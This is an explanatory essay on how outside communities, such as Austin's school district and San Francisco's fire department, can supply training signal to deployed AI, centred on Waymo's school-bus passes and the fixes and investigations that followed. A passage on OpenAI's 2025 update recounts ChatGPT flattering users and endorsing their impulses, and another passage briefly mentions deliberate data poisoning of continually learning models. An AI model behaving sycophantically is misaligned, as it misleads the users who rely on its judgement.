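# Can affected communities supply training signal to deployed AI?

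## How a deployed system changes, and what outsiders can give it

A deployed AI system is one already in public use, such as a driverless taxi, a filter that removes comments from a social network, or a program that turns speech into text. Its developers trained it on examples before release, but in use it sometimes encounters people or situations that those examples left out. People affected by the resulting mistakes often know much about what went wrong, and some offer to help. For example, the school district in Austin, Texas, lent seven buses and a parking lot to the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars kept passing stopped school buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Such offers are meant to supply training signal, which is any information that changes what a model learns. Whether they help depends on how a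 company changes a system already in use and on what the offer contains.

### From a report to a new version

The core of most such systems is a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input (camera images, a sentence, a recording) into an output (a path to drive, a score, a transcript). Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to what the developers want. The training pipeline is the whole process from collecting data to releasing a new version. The invented example below shows its stages.

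A robotaxi cuts through a funeral procession, and a mourner complains. The company logs the complaint with the time, the place and the car's number. A driving model can learn very little from this incident report because it does not contain what the cameras saw, so the company has to find the car's own recording of the moment. An engineer then decides whether to select the recording for further work, and may pass over a fault that has come up once in favour of faults that come up every day. If the engineer selects it, a person or a labelling program adds labels ("hearse", "procession") and perhaps a better course of action, such as waiting for the last car to pass. The company mixes the clip into a much larger body of ordinary driving, because a model trained only on processions may get worse at everything else, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The company then trains the model,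 tests the result and, if the tests go well, releases the new version to the fleet.

Waymo describes much the same order. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) starts with the Critic, a model that reviews driving logs and flags poor driving. The company then generates better alternatives to use as training data, tests the retrained system in simulation, and releases it only once its safety framework finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds "feedback from riders and communities" as a way to flag problems, so in the company's account outsiders can contribute at the first step. Neither post indicates how many changes began with such feedback, and Waymo clearly values its own cars' mileage most.

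### Why the car failed, and how to test the repair

Suppose the company had trained its robotaxis in a city where hearses carry flashing purple lights and every car in a funeral procession flies a small flag. The robotaxis gave way to 19 out of 20 processions there. The company then launched in a second city, where mourners only switch on their headlights, and robotaxis running the same model gave way to 8 out of 20. The situations the model met in the second city differed from those in its training data. This difference is called a distribution shift. The usual fix is to retrain on newer or additional data, which *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) treats as the basic maintenance operation for every type of model.

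Now a funeral home in the second city offers recordings of 50 processions. If the company trains the model on all 50 and then tests it on the same 50, it can't tell from a perfect score whether the model has learned to recognize processions in general or only those recordings. So the company trains on 40 and holds out ten for testing. If the new version gives way in 39 of the 40 but only five of the ten, the repair has largely failed, and the company would have missed this without the held-out test. Even a score of ten out of ten would be weak evidence that the model will give way to a procession across town if the funeral home filmed everything on one road behind one hearse, because the held-out recordings would be so similar to the others.

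The company also has to check that the car still does everything else properly, and this check can be too strict. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), which is about robots and other agents that learn from demonstrations and corrections, points out that a check that rejects every update will let no harmful ones through, but the system will not improve. A company that rejected every outside contribution would also have no record of accepting a harmful one.

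### Repairs that leave the model alone

Engineers can fix many errors without retraining the model, by correcting the ordinary code around it, adding a rule or moving a threshold. Waymo's cars, for example, have a separate validation layer that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks the ones that fail. But a rule about funeral processions would still need some way to recognise a hearse. As an example of a threshold, a comment filter might score each comment for abuse between 0 and 1 and remove everything above 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would keep some harmless comments that the filter now removes, but also some abusive ones, without changing the scores.

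In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. These steps stopped the harm without any retraining. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, similarly favours putting corrections first into a memory outside the model, where an operator can edit or delete them, and changing the weights less often, with tests for lost abilities around each change.

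This means that a community with a grievance may get the fastest repair by clearly describing the fault, without supplying any data. It also means that an improvement in the system's behaviour does not by itself prove that the company used what the community gave.

Most deployed models also do not learn during use. When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction affects the rest of that conversation but usually does not change the model. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, attribute this to the cost of training equipment, the risk of forgetting, and the new evaluation and safety checks that every update requires. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) regards the checks as the real obstacle, because benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one fixed version of a model and lapse when its weights change. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing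 non-model gains* (2026) adds that a model that kept learning after release might lose its safety training by accident, or because somebody deliberately fed it bad data. The risk of deliberate tampering gives companies a legitimate reason to be wary of outsiders' data, even when it is well-meant.

Some deployed models change faster than usual. Cursor releases a new version of its programming model as often as every five hours, using its customers' reactions as the training signal (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Each version still goes through collection, training, testing and release. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a more radical exception, a research model that adjusts its own weights and repaired a deliberately broken copy. That is still a research result, and the rest of this discussion assumes the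 ordinary, slower arrangement.

### What a community can offer

The most informative contribution is usually a demonstration, which is a recorded or staged example of a situation or of the right behaviour in it. The funeral home's recordings are demonstrations that show what a procession looks like in the second city, information the company lacks.

A label is a judgement about an example somebody already has. If the robotaxis have driven past hundreds of processions without anyone noticing, local people could mark them in the footage. Labels can reach the model quite directly. *Participatory AI* (2025), which compares several Scandinavian projects, found that students' annotations shaped what a model specialised in, whereas in a manufacturing project the researchers alone chose the technical methods.

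Ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, take less effort to give but provide much less information. A low rating shows that an output was bad, but not what a good one would have been. Tablan and colleagues measured how much this matters, using an AI agent that served simulated bank customers. The agent's weights stayed fixed, but it could write lessons into an external memory between four attempts at each of 97 tasks. When it learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times that of the agent without the memory. The feedback in this experiment was never wrong and the tasks repeated exactly, so gains in real deployments would probably be smaller.

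Training on ratings also takes a huge amount of data. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) for each new version because the signal is so noisy, and no school district or patients' group could produce that much. More ratings don't always help, either. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, and concluded that this had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

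Outsiders can also submit incident reports. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that one person's bad experience need not mean that the system has a fault, but that many similar reports about the same system can locate one precisely enough to act on. For example, a hospital might learn from such reports that its automatic note-taker makes mistakes when patients must take medicines on a schedule. As far as Dai and colleagues know, public mechanisms that collect and combine these reports are not yet in mainstream use. Instead, people mostly complain on social media. That worked for ChatGPT's flattery, which was widespread and easy to make fun of, but it works badly for faults that affect only a small group, which are the kind that concern most of the communities discussed here.

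Finally, people can write rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out how the company's models should behave, and OpenAI considers it when deciding which answers to reward in training. The public can also contribute to such rules. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used public input to write a chatbot's principles. A rule covers cases nobody has recorded yet, but it affects a system only through training or a system prompt, and its wording leaves room for interpretation in that process.

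### Commands

All of these can teach a system something, but a command only constrains it. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, local emergency officials can send robotaxi companies an electronic order to clear an area, and the companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each order must state its initial duration, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. When the order lapses, the cars may return without having learned anything from it about how to handle a street full of fire engines.

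Commands have advantages over data. They take effect in minutes, a company that ignores them risks its permit, and nobody has to persuade an engineer that they are worth using. If the city could close the road to robotaxis for an hour, the funeral would pass undisturbed, but someone would have to ask again for next week's funeral.

### What makes a contribution meaningful

Researchers have argued for years about what the public gets out of helping to build AI. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing". People already label images, solve picture puzzles to prove they are human and compensate for products' errors, often without consent, credit or pay, and the work benefits the system's owner. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, analysed 80 papers on participatory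 AI and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. They found that most projects consulted people about particular details but left the key design decisions to the developers. *The urban right to AI* (2026) calls this feedback "without decision rights".

The public seldom takes part in training models, judging by the 131 participatory projects that Mushkani (2026) catalogued in *Voices in the Loop*. People helped define the problem in 85 of them and collect data in 37, but took part in model training in only 16 and in model development in nine. The catalogue is incomplete because it relies on what projects have published, largely in English and German.

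Birhane, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, complained of a "lack of clarity on what meaningful participation entails". Here, "meaningful" means only that an outside contribution passes the tests of fit, uptake and visibility. This is a lower standard than the critics set, because a community's contributions could pass all three tests even if the community were unpaid and had no say in whether robotaxis use its streets.

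Material fits if it addresses the actual fault and is plentiful and varied enough to correct it. Fifty recordings of funeral processions do not help if the model recognised the hearse and the error was in the code that plans lane changes.

Uptake means that the material enters the pipeline. If the company thanks the funeral home for the recordings but stores them and never opens them, that isn't uptake. Using them only as a held-out test would count, because test results help the company decide which version to release.

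Visibility means that the community can tell whether the system's behaviour changed. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a public-sector ledger that would link each contribution to the change it led to, and to a before-and-after test that reviewers could rerun on later versions. Without a record like this, the mourners can judge only by what they see from the kerb. If a robotaxi waits for the next procession, they can't tell whether it is running a retrained model, obeying a new rule, or taking advice from a remote worker it contacted because its software had low confidence.

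## Austin's school buses and Waymo

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a stop sign on the side of the bus, and must stay stopped until the bus moves. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses to record drivers who don't stop. Between August 2025 and March 2026, the cameras also recorded Waymo's robotaxis illegally passing buses about two dozen times. The district sent tickets, wrote letters, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling, and lent the company its buses. Two federal agencies investigated the same events, so outsiders know more about this fault than they usually learn about a deployed system's mistakes.

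### What the cameras recorded

Austin ISD's bus drivers had not reported a problem. In September 2025, a phone video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving past a stopped school bus as students got off, which prompted the district to review its own footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, described how a recording becomes a ticket. Software picks out clips that may show a violation, staff at the contractor BusPatrol discard the weak ones, and the district's police decide whether to mail a ticket to the car's registered owner. Each ticket that reached Waymo was therefore a labeled incident report that people had checked twice, and Waymo could use it to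 find the car's own recording of the event.

By late October the district had counted 12 passes. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district wrote to Waymo on 29 October to ask for $2,100 in outstanding fines and an immediate repair, and that Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates". Austin ISD (2025) wrote again on 20 November, when its count had reached 19, including five passes since Waymo's reply. In one recording, a robotaxi drove on while the student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

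Waymo refused, and refused again when it announced a recall on 5 December, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Texas has barred cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), so Austin had no equivalent of the electronic orders that Californian officials can now send. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, had more leverage. It had opened an investigation on 17 October because of the Atlanta video. On 24 November Topka (2025), the director of its defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused the service, had a fix, and would file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later.

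The passes continued. Community Impact (2025) reported a 20th ticket on 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin reported four more passes between 11 December and 12 January. Pickford had counted 25 tickets by early March.

| Date | District's count | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | 12 | The district asks Waymo for a repair |
| 5 November | 14 | Waymo announces an update and starts installing it |
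| 20 November | 19 | The district demands a pause, three days after the last car received the update |
| 1 December | 20 | Waymo receives its first ticket since reporting the problem fixed |
| 13 December | 22 | Waymo collects data on the district's buses at about this time |
| 12 January 2026 | 24 | A remote worker wrongly tells a waiting robotaxi that it may go |
| Early March | 25 | The Texas Tribune reports the district's latest total |

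### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Its cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The feature requires the software to predict what nearby vehicles are about to do. If a robotaxi is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out, the robotaxi should move.

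This feature had caused no such trouble until Waymo changed its prediction method in a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, a robotaxi would correctly slow or stop for a school bus, but while it waited, the software would sometimes wrongly determine that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle. The software prioritised clearing the way over waiting, so the robotaxi drove on past the flashing lights. This could happen even when the sensors worked perfectly, because the error occurred in planning, after the car had recognised the bus and stopped.

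Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of passes. On 30 October a company committee decided to release the repair as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new version prioritises waiting for a bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way. The release also contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, but Waymo did not describe them or disclose whether it had retrained a model. A change of priorities that was ready within weeks sounds more like a repair to the code around the models than retraining, but that is a guess.

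More recordings of buses would have contributed little to this repair, because the engineers already knew what the law requires and had their own cars' logs. Outsiders could usefully tell them only that the cars were passing buses, and it is unclear how much they depended on the district even for that. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on without getting a ticket. But Waymo only later connected that case with the fault, and it decided to release the hotfix 13 days after NHTSA opened its investigation and one day after the district's first letter. Both the monitoring and the outside pressure may have contributed.

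Waymo owns all the cars and had updated every one by 17 November, so the recall it filed in December covered a repair it had already made and changed nothing on the road. The update and the recall were a single attempt at a fix, although the district has spoken of them as two attempts that both failed.

### Nineteen passes and twelve tickets

The district recorded 19 passes between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, but Waymo tied only 12 tickets to the recalled fault, the earliest from 25 September. (The district's count also stood at 12 in late October, but that is a coincidence.) The difference in dates explains part of the gap. The fault came from a release that most cars received in mid-September, so it is very unlikely to have caused a pass in August.

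The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in what the cars did. The recall covers cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on. Reporters at KXAN, the local station behind NewsNation's story, watched the district's videos and found several that matched. But in other videos the robotaxi did not stop for the bus, or drove past the first of its two stop arms and then braked abruptly alongside the bus. Those cars may have had a different fault. At least seven of the 19 passes lack a public explanation. The number may be higher, because some of Waymo's 12 tickets could have come from Atlanta, where police also cited the company, as Education Week (2026) reported.

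The dates also weaken one of Austin ISD's best-known complaints, that the five passes after 5 November proved the update did not work. Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, and the last of the 19 passes took place on the 14th, so some or all of those five cars may still have been running the old version. The district can still fairly complain that Waymo's letter gave it the false impression that the repair was complete.

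The passes after 17 November are much better evidence that something was still wrong. Waymo filed its report nine days after the 20th ticket, but linked none of the tickets after 14 November to the recalled fault. If Waymo sorted the tickets correctly, the hotfix resolved the fault it was meant for, and the robotaxis had at least one other problem with school buses.

### Four hours in a parking lot

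Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's director of transportation, offered Waymo the buses and the parking lot in early December. Waymo brought two cars, and the seven buses came from different manufacturers. He told School Transportation News that the session lasted four hours and that his staff did whatever the company's people asked. To his regret, Waymo's cars later committed "another two or three violations". The session was therefore probably in mid-December, since only the passes of 19 December and January would have come after it.

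Waymo described the session as a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, used similar words at a Senate hearing early in 2026, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses*. Such data is relevant to perception, the part of driving that turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the scene. The car has to recognise a school bus and distinguish red lights that mean "stop" from amber warning lights, brake lights and reflections.

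Waymo's fleet drives past school buses every day, but a staged session with seven buses in a parking lot can provide recordings that are certain to be labelled correctly. A driver can switch on the lights at an agreed moment while a robotaxi stands 20 metres away, then 50, then 100. In recordings from the street, somebody has to work out afterwards whether the lights were on, and in the difficult recordings this is hard to see. Buses from several manufacturers also add useful variety. But a parking lot has no oncoming traffic, no hills and no children stepping off the kerb. A model that recognised all seven buses there could still miss one partly hidden behind a lorry in wet weather.

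This data was not suited to the recalled fault, in which a robotaxi stopped for a bus but then gave priority to getting out of the way. Fixing that meant changing the car's priorities, which Waymo had done by December. The recordings may well have suited the remaining failures. A car that never slows down, or brakes only when it is already beside the bus, may have recognised the signals late or not at all. In the Atlanta case, Waymo said that its car could not see the flashing lights and the stop sign because it was coming out of a driveway that the bus was blocking. Recordings of different lights from different angles could help with failures like these.

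Hafezizadeh's disappointment is understandable, but the passes in the following weeks do not show that the session was useless, because Waymo would have had to take the recordings through its whole training pipeline before any car in Austin could behave differently. In mid-January the company was still "reviewing these learnings", it told FOX 7 Austin. Even the planning repair, which Waymo had treated as urgent, had taken between three and seven weeks from discovery of the problem to repair of the last car.

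### The wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented pass happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. Neither the recalled fault nor a sensor failing to detect the bus explains it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot regulate, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

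A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three ordinary cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance, the company's service of human advisers, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went by. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and none hit anyone.

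The software got the first part right and waited, as the November repair was supposed to make it do. It had low confidence in what its sensors had detected. The parking-lot recordings might help with this perception problem, since a model that recognized flashing lights with more confidence would need remote help less often. Waymo could also have addressed the problem without training, for example by giving its remote workers better instructions or a second look at the scene before a car passes a possible school bus. The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker gave the wrong answer.

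The worker's "No" was also a wrong label. If Waymo trained a model on such answers without checking them, the model would learn that a school bus with its lights flashing and both arms out has no active signals. A ticket from the district provides the correct label for the same moment. Outsiders could modestly improve the company's data this way because they have a camera on the other side of the event.

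The NTSB mentions another pass on 14 January, of a bus on a special-needs route, and The Verge describes one filmed on 19 January. With the 24 passes up to 12 January, these would make 26, one more than the number of tickets in March, so either one pass led to no ticket or one of the dates is wrong.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months from the opening of the investigation in January, which would put it in early 2027 at the soonest.

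### Did Waymo change too much at once?

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suspects that the school bus incidents stem from a larger change in Waymo's software. Older driverless cars used separate modules to detect objects, classify them and apply explicit safety rules. In end-to-end learning, a single model turns sensor data into driving decisions, based on patterns in a great deal of human driving. Cummings believes Waymo has been moving towards end-to-end learning, and she told The Verge that the incidents show "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture".

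Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, speculates along the same lines in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He argues that end-to-end systems will do better in ordinary traffic but will be "unruly" when engineers try to correct rare cases, and he regards the extra training data Waymo collected as a sign of this difficulty. He also points out that the problem appeared suddenly, after more than 100 million miles of driving, and that most of those miles are weak evidence about the current software because the cars drove them using earlier versions.

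Both argue from the pattern of failures. The recall report supports them on the timing, since Waymo traces the fault to an August software change. But the change it describes affected only how the car predicts what others will do, which is narrower than a new architecture. Waymo says publicly that it uses a mixture of the two approaches. Koopman also objects that the company's explanation does not match the many videos in which the car never visibly slowed. He is right that the explanation leaves those videos out, although Waymo's figure of 12 tickets already implies that the recalled fault does not account for every failure. His argument is weaker where he counts the update and the recall as separate failed repairs.

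How useful a community's data is depends on which of these accounts is right. If separate code ranks waiting for a bus above clearing the way, an engineer can change the ranking in an afternoon without the district's buses. If the ranking is only a tendency that one large model learned from examples, the engineer has to change it largely through more examples, and staged recordings of school buses become much more useful. The November hotfix looks like a change to separate code.

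Cummings and Koopman both thought that Waymo should have stayed away from school buses until it had solved the problem. Cummings estimated that a pause would mean losing about an hour and a half of service a day, but the hours the district requested in its letter add up to more than eight. Koopman suggested the less disruptive option of sending the cars down other streets. Districts publish the places and times of their bus stops, and Austin ISD has had an app for tracking its buses since 2016. Waymo could have used this information without retraining a model, and the timetable may have been the most useful data the district had that winter.

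### Do people learn faster than robotaxis?

"The Waymos were not learning," Pickford told The Texas Tribune. The district had sent out more than 7,000 tickets since August. His evidence was that about 98% of the drivers who received one in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo had received two dozen.

This comparison is flawed because the 98% are separate people, while Waymo's cars in Austin, about 200 by Koopman's figure, all run the same software. Waymo is a frequent repeat offender if it counts as one driver, but if each car counts as a driver, there might be hardly any repeat offenders, because the 24 tickets could have gone to nearly 24 different cars. Such a low count would not be reassuring, since a car that has had a ticket drives exactly like one that hasn't.

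It makes more sense to treat the fleet as one driver, but this driver meets vastly more buses than any person does. Suppose a man wrongly passes one in every 500 stopped school buses and learns nothing from tickets. If he meets ten more stopped buses between his first ticket and the end of term, his chance of getting a second is about 2%. If every driver in the city were like him, about 98% of those with a ticket would not get another, even though none had learned anything. A fleet of robotaxis that drove the same way and met 10,000 stopped buses would get about 20 tickets. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same standard of driving could produce both of the district's figures.

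Hafezizadeh offers some independent evidence that people do learn. He told School Transportation News that the district used to see 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year and now sees a little over 7,000, and that there are fewer repeat offenders. But NewsNation reported more than 6,700 tickets between August and late November 2025. If the 7,000 covers only part of a school year, illegal passes may not have decreased.

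Koopman compares the share of vehicles instead. Twenty-four tickets among 200 robotaxis come to 12%, against roughly 1% of human drivers. This avoids the question of repeat offences, but a robotaxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. If it met 12 times as many stopped buses, the two would have about equal rates of illegal passes per stopped bus, and that rate is the one that would settle the matter. Waymo is best placed to calculate it for its own cars, and its safety board looked at rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall. The company then claimed that its November update had made it "better than human drivers" around school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*, but it put no rates in the recall report.

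Pickford is right that a ticket can change a person's driving faster than it can change Waymo's, a difference the statistics obscure. A person can start driving more carefully on the day the ticket arrives, but every Waymo car keeps the fault until engineers have found the cause and released a new version. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) gives the fine as $300 a ticket, so 25 tickets cost the company $7,500, which can't add much urgency. When a repair does come, though, it reaches every car within days or weeks, including those that never passed a bus, while a ticket to a human driver improves only that person's driving.

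### The second federal investigation

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, International Business Times reported in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). (Waymo's recall of 4,488 vehicles later that month concerned police hand signals, among other things; see Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.) Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is investigating what caused them and whether the repair was adequate, but has not found that the repair failed.

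The public record from Austin can't account for that majority. The district counted 19 passes before 17 November 2025 and about six afterwards, and Atlanta's schools recorded only six in total. If NHTSA included all 19 of the earlier passes, it must know of at least 20 later ones, most of which haven't been made public. It may instead have counted Austin's passes differently. Bot Mutiny found only eight Austin citations listed in NHTSA's filing, and the agency had marked the total number of incidents as confidential. The period after the repair was also about four times as long as the one before it, so more incidents could have occurred after the repair even if the rate fell.

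Waymo told Reuters and TechCrunch, in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny, that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". A lack of citations would be much stronger evidence in Austin, where every school bus has cameras, than in most cities, where buses lack them and a ticket is unlikely. The Austin district recorded 19 passes in the first three months of one school year, and if Waymo is right, the district ticketed none in the first months of the next. The district could check this against its own records. Waymo's statement is also compatible with NHTSA's finding, since the later incidents may have happened before March or in places where nobody issued tickets.

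If the cars did improve, the recordings from the parking lot may have helped, but so may the undisclosed enhancements in the November release, better instructions for the remote workers, or a later version of the software. Peña told the Senate that Waymo had been reviewing each incident and had already put some of the resulting fixes into its software. He also mentioned the data collection in Austin but did not connect it to the fixes. No public record shows whether Waymo trained or tested a model on anything it recorded in those four hours.

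## Fire and police departments and robotaxis

Fire departments have mostly had to rely on written reports, whereas Austin's school district had cameras on every bus. On 22 January 2023, while a crew fought a fire on Hayes Street in San Francisco, "an electric car with no driver" kept moving towards the firefighters and their hoses. One firefighter yelled at it twice, banged on the hood and then smashed a window to make it stop. The department filed this as an "Unusual Occurrence". In June it renamed such reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", and by 8 August it had 55 in total, most written since May, according to Mission Local (2023), which published them all.

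The cars belonged to Waymo and Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi business. They blocked fire engines inside stations, stopped on hoses and turned in front of trucks that had their sirens on. On 21 March, during a violent windstorm, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape, caught fallen transit wires on their roofs and dragged them uphill until the tension stopped the cars. In June, a Waymo car blocked a fire engine in its station for more than eight minutes before anyone could switch the car to manual mode and move it.

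San Francisco had also counted almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless service began. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson, her deputy Darius Luttropp and colleagues reported this figure to the California Public Utilities Commission in *Safety Issues Regarding Driverless AV Interactions with First Responders* (2023), three days before the commission voted on the two companies' expansion. They thought the count probably covered only a fraction of the incidents. Neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly or how many of those stops had delayed an emergency crew, and Cruise did not disclose how long its stops lasted. State regulators collected no data on any of this. Nobody outside the companies could therefore calculate a rate, so the surge in reports after May might reflect worse driving or the growing number of cars the companies were putting on the road.

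A single collision had more effect on the regulators than the 55 reports. The commission approved the expansion, but about a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that was on its way to an emergency, and regulators halved Cruise's active fleet, according to The Hustle's *Where there’s smoke, there’s an autonomous vehicle blocking a fire*.

### What a written report leaves out

The reports were also weak training signal. On 5 August 2023, for example, a Waymo car stopped between a fire engine and a burning car, and firefighters had to walk around it with a pressurised water hose. An engineer who reads this report learns that the car should not have stopped there, but not why it did. The software may have failed to detect the fire, in which case it needs more examples of fires. It may have recognised the fire but found no route out that it rated as safe, which is a planning problem.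 Or the car may have requested remote assistance and still been waiting for an answer, in which case the company needs more staff.

The car's recording could settle the question, but only the company has it, and a report of "an electric car with no driver" doesn't identify the company. State rules don't guarantee that a recording exists. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the required data recorder as covering the 30 seconds before a collision, and a car that blocks an ambulance usually doesn't hit anything. Companies probably keep much more data for their own use.

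San Francisco got some evidence of what the recordings and company records can add. Nicholson and colleagues reported that when the companies reviewed a sample of the incidents, both attributed some to errors by their remote advisers. Firefighters could not have seen these errors from the street, and footage of fires would not have corrected them.

Particular kinds of emergency scene are also rare, though emergencies in general are common. San Francisco's busiest fire engine answers about 9,100 calls a year, or 25 a day, so a robotaxi fleet must often meet one with its siren on. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected rarity as an excuse, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" (NHTSA, 2026). But a model has to learn from particular scenes, and a wire lying across a street behind caution tape may come up only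 a few times a year. The 55 reports covered so many different situations that there were few examples of each. Koopman told Axios that people can "muddle through" a novel situation, and that machine learning performs worst in such situations (*Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*).

Still, a firefighter's report can contain information that the recording lacks. In the robotaxi's log, the stop beside the burning car might look like a success because the robotaxi stood still and hit nothing, but the firefighter knew that it was in the way of the hose. If the company attached that judgement to the recording, it would have a labelled example of a bad stop, much as a ticket from Austin's school district labels a bad pass. Only the company can match the report to the recording, and San Francisco had no way to check whether either company did.

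### What San Francisco asked for

In August 2023 the city asked the companies to make their cars better at perceiving caution tape, cones and wires, to make them respond promptly to people directing traffic, and to train their remote advisers better. It also proposed that the companies develop these improvements at their own expense in workshops with emergency crews, who would then evaluate the results. The workshops would produce much better training signal than the reports, because the cars' sensors would be running while firefighters laid out hoses and tape, everyone would know what the car should have done, and the crews could hold some scenes back for testing.

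Waymo (2024) says it used research with emergency officials in San Francisco and Phoenix, along with tests on a closed course, to develop better siren detection, responses to hand signals, and a secure way for emergency crews to take over a car. The company did not specify which of these features involved retraining a model. But this is a stronger statement than Waymo has made about Austin's school buses, because it connects outsiders' input to particular features.

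The takeover procedure is the easiest of these features for outsiders to check. In May 2023 a Waymo car stopped behind a San Francisco fire truck that was backing into its station. A firefighter leaned in through the window to speak to a Waymo attendant, who explained that neither of them could move the car, and the window rolled up while they were talking. The Texas Tribune reported that in March 2026 a police officer in Austin scanned a code on the side of a Waymo car, got in and drove it away within about a minute and a half of arriving. Waymo had credited feedback from emergency crews for the code. The code is an improvement, but adding it did not require the driving model to learn anything.

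On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for remote assistance at dark traffic lights that the staff could not keep up. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, and that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled for two minutes or longer. (Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area, so the larger figure probably counts some cars more than once.) One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the hotline Waymo runs for such calls. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

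Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. It had updated the whole fleet to handle dark junctions better and changed its staffing for large incidents, and it pointed out that its cars had crossed 7,000 dark junctions that night without trouble. Waymo could find this fault without data from firefighters because every request for help had passed through its own systems. The city mainly needed data from Waymo, which declined to disclose how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

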